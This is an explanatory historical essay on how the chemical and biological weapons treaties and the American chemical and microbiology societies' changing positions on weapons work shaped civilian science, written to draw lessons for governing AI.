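# How the Bans on Chemical and Biological Weapons Shaped Civilian Chemistry and Biology, and What This Suggests for AI

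## What do the treaties ban, and what do they leave to civilian science?

Chemical weapons injure or kill through the toxic action of chemicals. Biological weapons do so with disease-causing organisms or with toxins, the poisons that living organisms make. Chemists and biologists helped governments develop both during the twentieth century, and most governments have since given them up by treaty. The two main treaties, the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) of 1972 and the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) of 1993, ban states from developing, making or keeping these weapons. Both leave chemistry and biology legal, including the study of very dangerous substances.

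People who think about controlling AI, which also has civilian and military uses, often look to these treaties. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) reviews five international security arrangements, including the BWC and the CWC, for lessons about AI agreements, focusing mainly on inspections, voting rules and enforcement. A separate question is how the bans affected civilian chemists and biologists, including how they came to see their work, who paid for it, what they published and how safely they did it. That history bears on whether a ban on military use would make AI researchers more or less careful. Readers need to know what the treaties forbid, and when each rule was introduced, to interpret it correctly.

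### From a ban on use to a ban on possession

The first of these treaties, the *Protocol for the Prohibition of the Use of Asphyxiating, Poisonous or Other Gases* (1925), usually called the Geneva Protocol, bans the use of poison gas and bacteriological methods in war. It has no provisions on research, production or stockpiles. Its parties "agree to be bound as between themselves", and Zanders (2026), in *The 1925 Geneva Protocol*, explains that this wording makes the Protocol work as a contract. A state attacked with gas could reply in kind, and the ban did not protect states outside the agreement, colonies or insurgent groups. Many governments stated these limits in reservations when they joined, but most have since withdrawn them.

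Diplomats had considered going further. In 1920 Britain raised the issue of gas with a commission of military officers at the League of Nations, the forerunner of the United Nations. The officers answered that limits on peacetime production would not prevent wartime use and that a ban on laboratory research was out of the question. They wanted research to continue so that states could protect themselves against illegal attacks. A French delegate, René Viviani, added that stopping the use of gas would mean stopping its manufacture, which would be harder than controlling guns because of the nature of the chemicals. The next year Lord Robert Cecil, one of the League's founders, proposed asking scientists to publish everything they learned about war gases, on the theory that shared knowledge would make the weapons impracticable. The League's Assembly sent the idea to a committee. None of these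 proposals reached the Protocol, so a chemist who worked on gas in 1930 did not violate it.

The United States signed the Protocol in 1925, but the Senate did not consent to ratification for almost fifty years. American policy on germ weapons therefore first changed unilaterally. On 25 November 1969 President Richard Nixon renounced all biological weapons, calling their consequences "massive, unpredictable, and potentially uncontrollable" (*Remarks Announcing Decisions on Chemical and Biological Defense Policies and Programs*, 1969). He limited the country's biological programme to defence and asked the Senate to approve the Protocol.

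Chemical weapons got different treatment on the same day. The National Security Council's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969), which recorded the decisions for the departments concerned, set deterrence as the aim of the chemical programme and kept a capability to retaliate. Nixon gave up only the first use of chemical weapons, and the administration did not apply this pledge to tear gas or herbicides. American chemists could therefore still work on weapons that the government meant to keep, while American microbiologists could not. The two professions are useful to compare because one country applied different policies to them at the same time.

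The BWC opened for signature on 10 April 1972 and took effect on 26 March 1975. The US Senate approved it together with the Geneva Protocol in December 1974, and President Gerald Ford ratified both the following month. The parties promise "never in any circumstances" to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or retain biological weapons, so they give up the right to retaliate in kind. The promise does not mention use. The UN's disarmament office, UNODA, in *Biological Weapons Convention*, describes the treaty as a supplement to the Protocol that "effectively" bans use as well, since a state that keeps its promise has no biological weapons to use.

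The ban on chemical weapons came two decades later. The CWC, signed in 1993 and in force since 1997, bans their development, production, stockpiling, transfer and use in one text, and 193 states belong to it.

### The general purpose criterion

Under both conventions, whether work is legal depends on its purpose, a rule that lawyers call the general purpose criterion. The drafters could not simply ban a list of substances, because many toxic chemicals have ordinary uses and doctors need to study pathogens.

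For example, the nitrogen mustard HN2 appears in the OPCW's *Annex on Chemicals*, the CWC's lists of chemicals under special control, alongside sulfur mustard, the blistering agent of the First World War. (The OPCW, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, is the body in The Hague that carries out the convention.) The same molecule is also a medicine called mechlorethamine, which doctors have used against Hodgkin's disease. DrugBank, an online database of drugs, describes it as the prototype of anticancer chemotherapy. A few doses that a hospital pharmacy holds for patients are a drug, but the same compound made to injure people in war is a chemical weapon, even if nobody has yet put it into a shell.

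The treaties also limit quantities. The OPCW's *What is a Chemical Weapon?* sets out a "principle of consistency", under which the type and amount of a toxic chemical must suit its holder's stated peaceful purpose. Tonnes of an anticancer drug that hospitals use by the milligram would fail that test, even if labelled as medicine. The BWC similarly bans agents and toxins of types and in quantities that states cannot justify by "prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". Toxins fall under both treaties because they are chemicals that living things produce.

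The criterion also covers substances that appear on no list. Chlorine is widely used in industry and is on none of the CWC's lists, but it counts as a chemical weapon if someone means to use it as one. A newly invented poison comes under the ban immediately, without any amendment. This is generous to civilian science, since no substance or field of study is off limits as such. However, testing a sample is not enough to determine whether the law allows it, because someone also has to judge what the holder is doing.

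### Why defensive research stays legal, and why it is hard to recognise

That judgement is hardest in military laboratories. Defensive research covers detection, protection and treatment, such as sensors, gas masks, vaccines and antidotes, while offensive research aims at a usable weapon. Both conventions allow defensive research, because a treaty that forbade protection would leave the states that obeyed it exposed to any state that cheated. The League's officers gave a similar reason in 1920. Defensive work also has civilian value, and Nixon said in 1969 that research on immunisation could help against all kinds of disease.

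A scientist who designs a vaccine or a detector needs to know which organisms an enemy might choose and how they would behave, and a weapons designer starts with the same questions. The American decisions of 1969 reflect this overlap. Nixon's *Statement on Chemical and Biological Defense Policies and Programs* (1969), published in the Public Papers of the Presidents, confined biological research to "defensive measures such as immunization and safety measures". The memorandum to the departments, then top secret, added that this did not rule out research into "those offensive aspects" of biological agents that officials needed to understand in order to choose their defences. The addition was probably common sense, but an outsider could not have told from the public statement what a defensive programme might include.

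Some signs do separate the two kinds of work. The BWC bans munitions and other means of delivery designed for hostile use, which vaccine projects don't need. Large quantities of an agent are another sign if they have no medical use. Early laboratory work is much harder to classify, because two teams with opposite aims may run the same experiment. An outsider then has to rely on circumstances, such as whether the team publishes and who may visit. Cecil's 1921 proposal made some sense in this respect, because a programme that publishes its results gives other states something to check.

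### Inspectors for chemistry, none for biology

Unlike the BWC, the CWC has a permanent organisation, the OPCW, to check compliance. The CWC's annex sorts selected chemicals into three schedules. Member states declare relevant stocks and facilities, and OPCW inspectors visit them. Inspectors also carry out fact-finding missions after alleged attacks, and a member can request a "challenge inspection" of another member. The general purpose criterion defines what counts as a chemical weapon, while the schedules determine where inspectors look first, and therefore which civilian companies and laboratories deal with them directly.

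The BWC has no inspectors and no lists for them to work from. Its parties meet about every five years in review conferences, exchange information voluntarily, and promise under Article IV to prevent biological weapons work on their own territory. A state that suspects another can consult it or complain to the UN Security Council, where the five permanent members hold vetoes. The UN Secretary-General can investigate the alleged use of biological weapons, which the Geneva Protocol bans, but not a suspicious laboratory. Wasil and colleagues conclude that the lack of verification has undermined the BWC, citing mainly the secret Soviet programme, which was exposed by defectors rather than by the treaty's own procedures. They also report that the United States rejected a proposed verification method because of concerns about proprietary information, so the commercial interests of civilian biology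 helped to keep inspectors out. A biologist who complies with the BWC may therefore never meet anyone who enforces it, whereas a plant that handles listed chemicals may have to admit international inspectors.

Governments are still trying to narrow the difference. A working group has spent four years on proposals for the next review conference, in 2027, covering seven areas that include compliance and verification, scientific developments and national laws. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026), the group had five negotiating days left after its August session to finish its report. Delegates had moved closer to agreement on a mechanism that would review new science and report annually to the parties. They remained far apart on transfer controls. Some wanted easier access to biological materials and know-how for peaceful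 work, while others insisted on the right to refuse exports that might help a weapons programme. Both sides can cite the treaty, since Article III forbids helping anyone to acquire such weapons and Article X promises the fullest possible exchange for peaceful ends.

The group met again in Geneva on 7 December 2026. *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reports that Secretary-General António Guterres reminded delegates in a video message that the convention still had no way to verify compliance and no permanent body to assess scientific developments.

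### Four things that people call "the ban"

Writers who say "the ban" changed biology or chemistry may be referring to any of four things, which came at different times and bind different people.

The Geneva Protocol bans the use of chemical and biological weapons in war and places no limits on laboratory research. The two conventions ban possession and development, so they apply directly to research, though they still bind states. Nixon's 1969 renunciation took effect through orders to American departments. It bound no other country, and a later president could have reversed it. Individual scientists are bound by domestic law. As the OPCW explains in *To exclude completely the possibility of the use of chemical weapons*, each party to the CWC must make it a crime for people to do what the convention forbids to states. In 2004, Security Council Resolution 1540 required all states, whether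 or not they had joined the treaties, to have controls that keep biological, chemical and nuclear weapons away from private groups.

The dates rule out some explanations. If a microbiologist at Fort Detrick, the centre of the American biological weapons programme, lost a job or changed fields in 1970, the BWC cannot have been the cause because it did not yet exist, but Nixon's order may have been. If a university adopted a new rule for storing toxins in 2005, a domestic law is a likelier cause than either convention, although that law may have been passed to implement a convention. Anyone who claims that a ban affected civilian research has to identify which of the four was responsible and show that the change would not have happened anyway.

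### Safety culture, biosafety and biosecurity

The bans' effect on safety matters most for the comparison with AI, and the terms here are also easy to confuse. *The vital importance of a web of prevention for effective biosafety and biosecurity* (Novossiolova, Whitby and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes biosafety, the effort to prevent accidental infection or release, from biosecurity, the effort to prevent theft and deliberate misuse. For example, a sealed cabinet that protects a technician from a virus serves biosafety, and a lock on the freezer serves biosecurity.

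Safety culture means the shared habits by which a group notices hazards, reports mistakes and stops unsafe work even when stopping sets the group back. A laboratory with excellent equipment has a poor safety culture if a student who spills something keeps quiet for fear of punishment. These habits are harder to count than equipment and written rules, which will limit how much anyone can prove about them.

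The bans do not depend on any of this. A vaccine laboratory can be careless and still comply fully with the BWC, and good procedures do not make a weapons laboratory compliant. At the Eighth Review Conference, in 2016, the parties tried to link the subjects by encouraging voluntary standards for biosafety and biosecurity, codes of conduct and a "culture of responsibility" among scientists. These are recommendations, and the responsibility is mainly to know the treaty and refuse to help anyone break it, which scientists can do even if they handle samples unsafely.

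Nixon's memorandum also ordered the Secretary of Defense to "continue to develop controls and safety measures" in the biological programme, and gave a similar order for the chemical programme, which was keeping its weapons. Some of the safety work was already under way while the weapons programme was running, hence the word "continue", and this is a reason to be cautious about crediting the renunciation with making American laboratories safer.

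## Why did American chemists first oppose a gas ban and later support it?

The Geneva Protocol left chemists free to study and make poison gas, yet the American Chemical Society (ACS), the main professional body of American chemists, opposed it. In August 1925, weeks after American delegates signed the treaty, the ACS resolved that the United States should not ratify it. The ACS reversed its position in 1970, and over the next two decades chemists and chemical companies helped governments negotiate the much stricter Chemical Weapons Convention. The Protocol alone does not explain this change well, because by 1970 it had been in force for 42 years and the United States still had not joined.

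### What the war gave chemists

According to Matoušek's *The Chemical Weapons Convention and the Role of Engineers and Scientists*, the idea of using gas as a weapon came from scientists, not the army. Fritz Haber, who directed a research institute in Berlin, proposed releasing chlorine from steel cylinders. He assured the German Emperor that this would not break Germany's 1899 promise not to fire gas projectiles, because the attack would use no projectiles. German troops carried it out near Ypres, in Belgium, on 22 April 1915. Chlorine was an ordinary raw material for synthetic dyes, and Germany made more than 90 per cent of the world's supply of those dyes. A strong chemical industry now looked like a military asset, and chemists in other countries could tell their governments so.

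The American Chemical Society (ACS) began enlisting American chemists for war work in 1915. When the United States entered the war in April 1917, the Bureau of Mines, rather than the army, took charge of gas work at first. The bureau was a civilian agency that already studied the gases that kill miners. By the end of May it had brought in 118 chemists from 21 university laboratories, three companies and three federal agencies. Some had worked on modest problems. Lee Lewis, after whom the blister agent lewisite is named, had worked on cleaner water for swimming pools. George Burrell, who ran the research division, had used gases only against small pests.

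In 1918 the War Department moved this work into the Chemical Warfare Service, a new branch of the army built around chemistry. The branch had its own laboratories and a factory at Edgewood Arsenal in Maryland that was making 30 tons of mustard gas a day by the Armistice. About 500 members of the ACS served in the branch. The end of the war put the branch, its laboratories and its factory at risk.

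### Selling gas as humane

Many soldiers wanted to be rid of gas. Peyton March, the army's Chief of Staff, called it barbarous, and Congress was looking for savings. *As Is Proper in Republican Form of Government* (Faith, 2010) describes how General Amos Fries, who led the Chemical Warfare Service, responded with a publicity campaign. In September 1919 he gathered former gas officers to fund and run it. One of them organised veterans to lobby Congress, and another worked through his contacts in the chemical industry. Fries also had the American Chemical Society speak up for the Service, according to the online exhibit *U.S. Chemical Warfare Service*, and in 1920 Congress made the Service a permanent branch of the army.

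The campaign's main argument was that gas was more humane than other weapons. Fries's officers judged this by the share of casualties who died. Army medical records listed 70,552 American soldiers injured by gas, of whom 1,221, or less than 2 per cent, had died. According to EBSCO, a reference publisher, opponents of the Protocol later cited death rates of 3 per cent for gas casualties and 25 per cent for artillery casualties.

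These numbers were weaker evidence than they looked. Faith points out that the army's figures came from field hospitals and so left out men whom gas killed on the battlefield. British interviews with German prisoners in 1917 suggested that in some attacks a quarter or more of the casualties had died. A death rate also doesn't measure what the survivors went through. And the figures described soldiers, most of whom carried masks, so they were poor evidence that gas would be humane against civilians. *Can We Outlaw Poison Gas?* (1927), published by the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom, asked what would happen when aircraft sprayed New York or Paris, where there would be far more victims and they would be the least able to protect themselves.

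The Service was also inconsistent about whether gas was humane. The December 1925 issue of the magazine that the Chemical Warfare School (1925) published at Edgewood called gas "a powerful but humane weapon" and, on the same page, printed Fries's motto that science brings permanent peace "by making war intolerable".

Fries also wanted civilian uses for war gases, so that the public would see them as ordinary chemistry. Insecticides succeeded, but attempts to clear crows from farms and barnacles from boats failed. The most ambitious claim, that chlorine cured colds and influenza, rested on little more than the observation that workers in Edgewood's chlorine plant had caught less influenza than their colleagues. In May 1924 the Service sat President Calvin Coolidge in a chamber of dilute chlorine on three successive days, after which he declared his cold gone. It went on to treat 23 senators,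 146 members of the House and about a thousand of their staff, friends and relatives. Fries admitted that nobody had kept accurate records, but said that most had recovered. In 1925 researchers at the University of Minnesota compared treated patients with untreated ones and found that both groups recovered at the same speed. The Service's doctors had published in a leading medical journal, but they also had an institution to save, and they had not run this obvious test themselves.

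### The resolution of 1925

Delegates signed the Protocol on 17 June 1925, and the Society's council adopted its resolution on 3 August, during the annual meeting in Los Angeles. *Poison in War* (1925), in New Zealand's Auckland Star, reported that the chemists called the ban a menace to humanity and to the safety of the United States, and accused pacifists of undermining national defence. They argued that prohibiting gas meant "the abandonment of humane methods for the old butchery of attack". They added that the Protocol went no further than the treaty agreed at the Washington naval conference of 1921–22, so ratifying it would only hinder defence research.

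The last argument was wrong on a plain reading. The Protocol put no limit on research, and it duplicated nothing in force, since the Washington treaty had lapsed when France refused to ratify it because of its rules on submarines. But the chemists may have been more worried about budgets than law. Supporters of the Service told the Senate that Congress was unlikely to pay to prepare for a kind of war that the country had renounced. That is a reasonable prediction, and it means that a ban on use alone can threaten research that it does not mention. The women's league also linked ratification to funding, but argued that refusing to ratify would pull money and scientific effort away from work "on behalf of life".

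The Senate had approved the gas clause of the Washington treaty unanimously in 1922, seven weeks after the signing. It did not debate the Geneva Protocol for almost eighteen months. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who campaigned against chemical and biological weapons, wrote in *The United States and the Geneva Protocol of 1925* (1969) that the Coolidge administration expected another easy passage and did almost nothing to prepare for the debate. Meanwhile the Chemical Warfare Service, the American Legion (the largest veterans' organisation), the ACS and parts of the chemical industry organised the opposition. The ACS lobbied every senator. After three days of debate in December 1926, the State Department saw that it lacked the votes and withdrew the treaty, which stayed in committee until President Truman took it back in 1947.

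The Society was one of several opponents of the Protocol, and the administration's carelessness helped them all, so we cannot say that the chemists defeated it. It is also unclear how many chemists agreed with their council. Hamilton Fish, a congressman who had helped to write the American Legion's constitution, said in 1927 that 90 per cent of the members at any Legion post would vote for the treaty their leaders opposed. Fish supported the treaty and was guessing, but chemists may also have disagreed with their leaders. The Society's later votes may not reflect its members' views either.

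### The reversals of 1970 and 1973

By September 1969, when Meselson wrote, 84 countries had joined the Protocol, including every other member of NATO and every other nuclear power. President Nixon sent it back to the Senate in August 1970. At the ACS national meeting in Chicago the next month, the board of directors voted on 13 September to support ratification, and the council did the same on 15 September.

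Alan Nixon, the Society's president, quoted the full resolution three years later in a letter to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee (Nixon 1973). The resolution backs "the recent action of the President of the United States" in submitting the treaty, urges the Senate to ratify it, and states that it supersedes the "contrary resolution" of 3 August 1925. It gives no reason for the change and does not mention the old claim that gas is humane.

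In 1970 the Society supported the Protocol on the President's terms, which included an exception for tear gas and herbicides. American forces were using both in Vietnam. In December 1969 the UN General Assembly had voted 80 to 3, with 36 abstentions, to interpret the Protocol as banning them too. The United States, Australia and Portugal voted against.

The exception revived the argument of the 1920s in a milder form. Its defenders said that tear gas allowed soldiers to deal with an enemy hiding among civilians without killing everyone. Meselson accepted that this could happen, but found that the army had used most of the roughly 7,000 tons spread in Vietnam for ordinary combat, for example to drive enemy soldiers out of cover and into gunfire. He thought the shift from sparing civilians to ordinary combat was almost inevitable, because an army with gas shells everywhere has far more occasions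 to use them in battle than to protect bystanders. He also warned that governments could agree on a simple rule of "no gas", but that there was no equally simple line between permitted and forbidden gases.

The Society's committee on public affairs returned to the subject in 1973, prompted "especially", Alan Nixon wrote, by the administration's exception. On 1 June the board endorsed, with one dissent, a Senate resolution sponsored by Hubert Humphrey that called for ratification without qualification, and the council agreed on 28 August. Charles Price, a University of Pennsylvania chemist and former president of the Society, testified to a House subcommittee in May 1974, and in September the Society asked President Ford for a meeting. In November Price (1974) wrote to Senator Jacob Javits, whose earlier connection with the army's chemical corps gave his views weight, and sent a copy to Meselson.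 By then Price was also chairman of the Council for a Livable World, an arms-control group.

Ford did not accept their reading of the Protocol. When the United States ratified it in January 1975, his government still held that the treaty did not cover tear gas and herbicides. But as national policy, the government gave up the first use of herbicides in war and, with some exceptions, of tear gas.

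### Whose interests had changed?

Most of the Society's members worked in industry, so the membership figures do not support the explanation that university chemists had taken it over from industrial ones. Alan Nixon told the Senate that about 70 per cent of members worked in industry, 20 per cent in academic institutions and 10 per cent in government and nonprofit bodies. A year later his successor put the shares at 60, 25 and 15 per cent of about 109,000 members. Both sets of figures must be rough estimates, since ten thousand chemists did not leave industry in a year.

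The companies had no vote, and both presidents pointed this out in their letters to politicians. The Society reversed its position in 1970, before the leaders of the industry that employed its members changed their minds. In the 1960s the industry was still lobbying against the Protocol and for more spending on chemical weapons.

Industrial chemists, though, had come to see gas differently. In the 1920s the army was a patron of chemistry, and the war had made the profession's reputation. By the late 1960s a connection with weapons was more likely to embarrass a company, and students were demonstrating against recruiters from Dow Chemical, which made napalm. Few of the old gas officers were still working, since a chemist who was 25 at the Armistice would have been 77 in 1970. Their departure made it easier for the profession to change its position, but they had been leaving for years before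 it did, so this cannot explain the timing.

The date fits the President's decision much better, and the resolution cites him. His decision also weakened the strongest argument from 1925, that the Protocol endangered the country. Chemists could not easily keep saying this when the commander in chief was asking for the Protocol and keeping chemical weapons for retaliation. Meselson had argued that the United States would gain little by using nerve gas first. Against an army with masks and protective suits, it would complicate the fighting for both sides without giving either much advantage, and it would encourage poorer countries to acquire their own gas. This argument may have persuaded some chemists, but the resolutions do not mention it.

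The chemists followed their government in 1970 but went beyond it in 1973, when the Society opposed the President's administration on the point that mattered most to the administration. Deference to the President cannot explain that second step, and the documents suggest that the reason was Vietnam. Microbiologists had a sharper dispute over weapons work in the same period, and they began it without waiting for a president to act. The treaty did contribute something to the chemists' second step, because it gave the Society a definite text to defend. The Society could insist on a rule "without qualification" only because the rule already existed and others could qualify it.

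### Why an industry accepted inspectors

The United States kept its chemical weapons after ratification in 1975. Diplomats in Geneva had already begun to discuss a complete ban, and the talks lasted until 1992. Independent scientists took part throughout, most persistently the members of Pugwash, a series of arms control conferences that scientists founded in 1957. From the 1960s its study group on chemical and biological disarmament met at least once a year, mostly in Geneva, so that outside experts could talk with the negotiators. Diplomats relied on yearly analyses of the talks from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. The World Federation of Scientific Workers produced studies of chemical disarmament in 1983 and 1986, each in four languages.

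Matoušek, a Czech chemist who contributed to those studies, believes that such a sophisticated treaty could not have existed without the expertise of such people and their organisations. He had reason to think well of the effort because he took part in it. He also credits the military and industrial experts on national delegations, who had more direct influence than any outside group. His best evidence is the general purpose criterion, which had to be written by people who understood how quickly chemistry changes. The drafters had also learned from the Biological Weapons Convention's lack of inspections. Chemists' own statements of professional duty, such as the Hague Ethical Guidelines of 2015, came long after the treaty.

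In practice, inspections needed the industry's consent, because inspectors would have to enter private plants. Companies had reasons to refuse, since declarations cost money and inspectors could learn their manufacturing secrets. Yet the Chemical Manufacturers Association, the main American trade group, worked with the negotiators through the 1980s and asked for changes to the draft in 1987. By early 1989 negotiators were testing inspections at a working plant, and that September chemical makers from around the world endorsed the ban. Individual companies had also become unwilling to supply the weapons. In 1990 Occidental Chemical refused to sell the army an ingredient for a new nerve-gas shell, and the government gave up its attempt to force the sale.

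The chemical industry probably came to support a ban in large part to repair its reputation. In 1984 seven manufacturers of Agent Orange, the herbicide that American forces had sprayed in Vietnam, settled a lawsuit by veterans, and Monsanto's share was about $83 million. That December a gas leak at a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Supporting a weapons ban was a way to improve the industry's image, and it cost little in sales because few companies made anything for the weapons programme. But inspectors looking for hidden weapons do not check whether storage tanks are safe, so a company could win credit for backing the convention without making an accident like Bhopal any less likely at its own plants.

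The drafters also made inspections easier to accept. The treaty places its tightest controls on chemicals that have almost no commercial use, and it has a separate annex on protecting confidential information. Concerns about commercial secrecy helped to keep inspectors out of biology, but in chemistry negotiators addressed them by discussing how inspectors would behave on site.

American companies also had a commercial motive to support the convention, which restricts trade in some of the listed chemicals with countries that have not joined. When the Senate considered it in 1996 and 1997, these companies stood to lose foreign customers if the United States stayed out. Senator Jesse Helms, the chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee, warned that the convention would burden American business. The trade association disputed this and lobbied for ratification, and the Senate gave its consent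 in April 1997, five days before the convention came into force.

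## How did microbiologists break with weapons work?

The American Society for Microbiology (ASM), the field's main professional body, cut its formal tie to the army's biological weapons laboratories in 1968. That was a year before President Nixon renounced the weapons and four years before the Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature, so neither can have caused the break. Members who thought germ warfare immoral started the dispute. They lost heavily when they made moral arguments, but won after they switched to arguing that the tie was bad for the profession.

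### Friends at Detrick

Until 1961 the ASM called itself the Society of American Bacteriologists. The society had fewer than 2,000 members in 1943, when the army opened Camp Detrick, and Ira Baldwin, Detrick's wartime scientific director, later recalled that he had known practically every bacteriologist in the country. Baldwin became the society's president in 1944. Half of the presidents who served between 1930 and 1970 had some connection with biological weapons research. Some had only held a wartime contract or sat on an advisory panel, but eight had served at Detrick. Riley Housewright was Detrick's scientific director while he was the society's president in 1966.

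Some of these leaders believed in the weapons. Walter Nungester, the society's president in 1951, complained to the Pentagon that the country was doing too little to prepare to use them offensively. Others cared more about the standing of their field. Bacteriologists in government earned less than biochemists on the same grade, and in the 1950s the society's leaders campaigned to raise their pay. Detrick employed many bacteriologists, so the campaign helped the weapons laboratory whatever the campaigners thought of its work.

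Working at Detrick was also an ordinary step in a scientific career. Thomas Matney went there in the early 1950s to avoid the Korean War draft, then took a doctorate at the University of Texas with the help of data from Detrick. He returned to Detrick for four years and spent the rest of his career at Texas. His professor, Orville Wyss, who became president of the society in 1965, had sent other students along the same route.

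In 1955 the society's president, H. Orin Halvorson, who also advised the Army Chemical Corps, set up a permanent Committee Advisory to Fort Detrick. The society copied the idea from the American Chemical Society, which had a similar committee for the army's chemists at Edgewood. Members were volunteers who needed security clearances, so a president might not be allowed to read the findings of a committee he had appointed. They visited Detrick for a day or two at a time, spent a few hours in laboratories close to their own research, and told the scientific director what they thought of the work. The army could have hired the same experts privately, so its main gain from the committee was the society's endorsement.

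### Twenty years of silence

The society avoided any public position on germ weapons for two decades, and its leaders worked to keep it that way. Salvador Luria, a bacterial geneticist, tried to change this in 1947. He was a Jewish refugee who had left Italy because of its antisemitic laws and fled Nazi Europe, and he later campaigned in the United States for civil rights and nuclear disarmament (Wilson 2022, *Honoring Salvador Luria, longtime MIT professor and founding director*). He and a few colleagues drafted a resolution for the annual meeting that warned that biological warfare was even harder to control than atomic warfare and called for cooperation through the United Nations. They asked Stuart Mudd of the University of Pennsylvania to present it because he had never worked for Detrick and could speak without breaking secrecy rules.

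The president, Thomas Francis, referred the resolution to a committee of five that included two men who had done wartime research for Detrick. The committee never returned it. The comparison with the atomic bomb had annoyed many members, and Baldwin later wrote that exaggerating the bomb's power had led to unfortunate security rules for physicists. A few months after the meeting, an international congress of microbiologists in Copenhagen condemned biological warfare by acclamation. Mudd and Luria attended, but the leaders of the American society did not control the agenda.

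In 1952 North Korea and China accused the United States of attacking their troops with germs. Richard Donovick, who worked for a drug company's research institute, privately suggested that the society consider a resolution against biological warfare, like one that British microbiologists had adopted. Many of the society's members had worked on the weapons, and its secretary, Henry Scherp, answered that a resolution would be hypocritical "unless the Society is prepared to anathematize all of these people". Donovick withdrew the idea, saying he was "not anxious to become a martyr".

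He had some reason to worry. Over dinner at an officers' club, Michael Doudoroff, a Berkeley bacteriologist, criticised the university's link with a navy biological laboratory, and an unnamed colleague then prompted the FBI to investigate him. Doudoroff lost his federal research funding. His views on the laboratory may not have been the only cause, since he had also opposed the University of California's loyalty oath. He and his ally Roger Stanier were quieter afterwards. The society's silence is poor evidence of what its members believed, because some approved of the weapons, others were afraid, and former Detrick scientists who had doubts could not discuss what they knew.

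By the 1960s the silence had also begun to hurt Detrick. The society had about 12,000 members in 1968, more than twice as many as in 1956, and many of the newer members had never met the people who ran the weapons laboratory or heard of the advisory committee.

### The committee becomes news

In January 1967 the journalist Elinor Langer reported in *Science* that the committee existed and that the society's latest president was Detrick's scientific director. Neither fact was secret, since the society printed the committee's membership in its own documents. The Vietnam War made them newsworthy, because scientists were signing a petition that asked President Johnson to stop using tear gas and herbicides there. Science News, in *5,000 Scientists vs. CBW* (1967), gave the size of the opposition in its headline. (CBW stands for chemical and biological warfare.)

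Alvin Clark of Berkeley, president of the society's Northern California branch, invited Housewright to discuss the subject. Clark suggested a panel on its professional, political and moral aspects and mentioned the Nuremberg trials. Housewright declined, saying that the fund for the lecture was meant for purely scientific subjects, although the branch had used it the year before for a talk on the society's history. He wrote privately that he saw no purpose in sending a "sacrificial goat".

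The first vote came at the national meeting in New York that May. Issar Smith of the Albert Einstein College of Medicine and his allies circulated a petition that condemned biological weapons research, named the committee's members and called for the committee to be dissolved. They forced a vote on dissolving it and lost by roughly 300 to 30. The figures come from Merrill Snyder, a Detrick supporter, who recalled them a year later, but nobody seems to have disputed that the defeat was overwhelming.

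### What the Californians argued about

Clark's branch held its own meeting on 11 November 1967. J. H. Rothschild, a retired Chemical Corps general, argued that gas and germs could be more humane than bullets, much as General Fries had argued for gas in the 1920s. *The plagues of Fort Detrick* (Smith, 1968) quotes him as saying that before he retired he could speak "only of the defensive" and never of the offensive, so the microbiologists in the room had rarely heard the case for the weapons from someone free to make it.

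Joshua Lederberg, a geneticist and Nobel laureate, called biological warfare "inherently a suicidal activity". He feared that armies would test new agents on too few people to know how they would behave among millions, and that an arms race would multiply such work a hundredfold. He wanted the army to publish its research, partly because the same knowledge might help against natural epidemics, but he did not ask it to stop.

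Two members of the advisory committee also spoke, but they defended it weakly. William Romig had spent five days at Detrick in three years and said he still knew little about biological warfare. James Moulder, the new chairman, doubted that the committee could influence policy. He said that dissolving it would not harm the weapons programme, since the army could get the same advice from the same people.

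The audience spent little time on whether the weapons were wrong and more on how the public saw the committee's work for Detrick. Allen Marr said he resented any use of the society to make the army's work look acceptable, and that his personal opinion of the work was irrelevant. R. L. Dimmick asked whether he would object to a committee that advised the Public Health Service. Marr replied that the Public Health Service was not in political trouble and that nobody was protesting against it. Another speaker thought that what the committee did for Detrick mattered less than what the editor of the *Chicago Maroon*, a student newspaper, believed it did.

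One participant wanted to keep the committee. He proposed filling it with both supporters and opponents of germ warfare, all with clearances, to give the society a Trojan horse inside the army. If the army ignored them, he said, the society could apply pressure. But the army decided who received a clearance, and Moulder had already said that the committee had nowhere to send an opinion on policy.

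On 9 December Clark presented a resolution to about 50 of the 250 members of the Northern California Branch of the American Society for Microbiology. A motion to refer it to a study group passed on the acting chairman's casting vote, then failed by 20 to 19 when the secretary-treasurer, who had been counting hands, pointed out that he had forgotten to vote. The branch sent the resolution to all its members for a postal ballot, with arguments on both sides.

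The resolution said that biological weapons were a hazard to humans and other species, but its case against the committee was about procedure. The army's scientific director could veto the committee's members, the committee kept its conclusions secret, and it was a "source of possible embarrassment" to a society with branches in Mexico and Brazil. The sponsors asked what the society's legal position would be if it advised the Mexican and Brazilian armies on biological warfare.

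Dimmick, who described himself as "principally a pacifist", wrote the main argument against the resolution. He thought it committed colleagues to ethical positions that a scientific society should not take. He also feared that if microbiologists announced that any of their research might serve germ warfare, the public would conclude that all of it was unethical. He was willing to dissolve the committee, but only for reasons such as its being useless or unrepresentative. Another opponent, Bessie May, suggested asking for dissolution in plain English, without the moral and political overtones. Clark's critics were therefore closer to him on the committee than their "no" votes suggest.

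### Luria's speech

By then the advisory committee, meeting at Detrick on 27 and 28 November, had already voted unanimously to recommend its own dissolution. Its members had different reasons, and could agree on the vote as long as nobody said what it meant. Moulder thought that a scientific society should not keep a standing committee for any government agency. Erling Ordal and Joe Wilson regretted that the committee had lost its influence since the army reorganised the Chemical Corps, and would have preferred a stronger one. Luria, who was about to become the society's president, objected to the weapons themselves.

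Meanwhile Detrick was losing support among active researchers. For its twenty-fifth anniversary, in April 1968, it planned a genetics symposium with the American Institute of Biological Sciences. Researchers in New York organised a protest, and 16 of the 20 invited speakers withdrew. The institute was divided but remained a sponsor, and the symposium's organisers found substitutes, including Romig. Withdrawing was harder than voting, because each speaker gave up a place on the programme under his own name. Some may have withdrawn only to avoid criticism from colleagues, but that too shows how far opinion had moved since Detrick's 1959 symposium.

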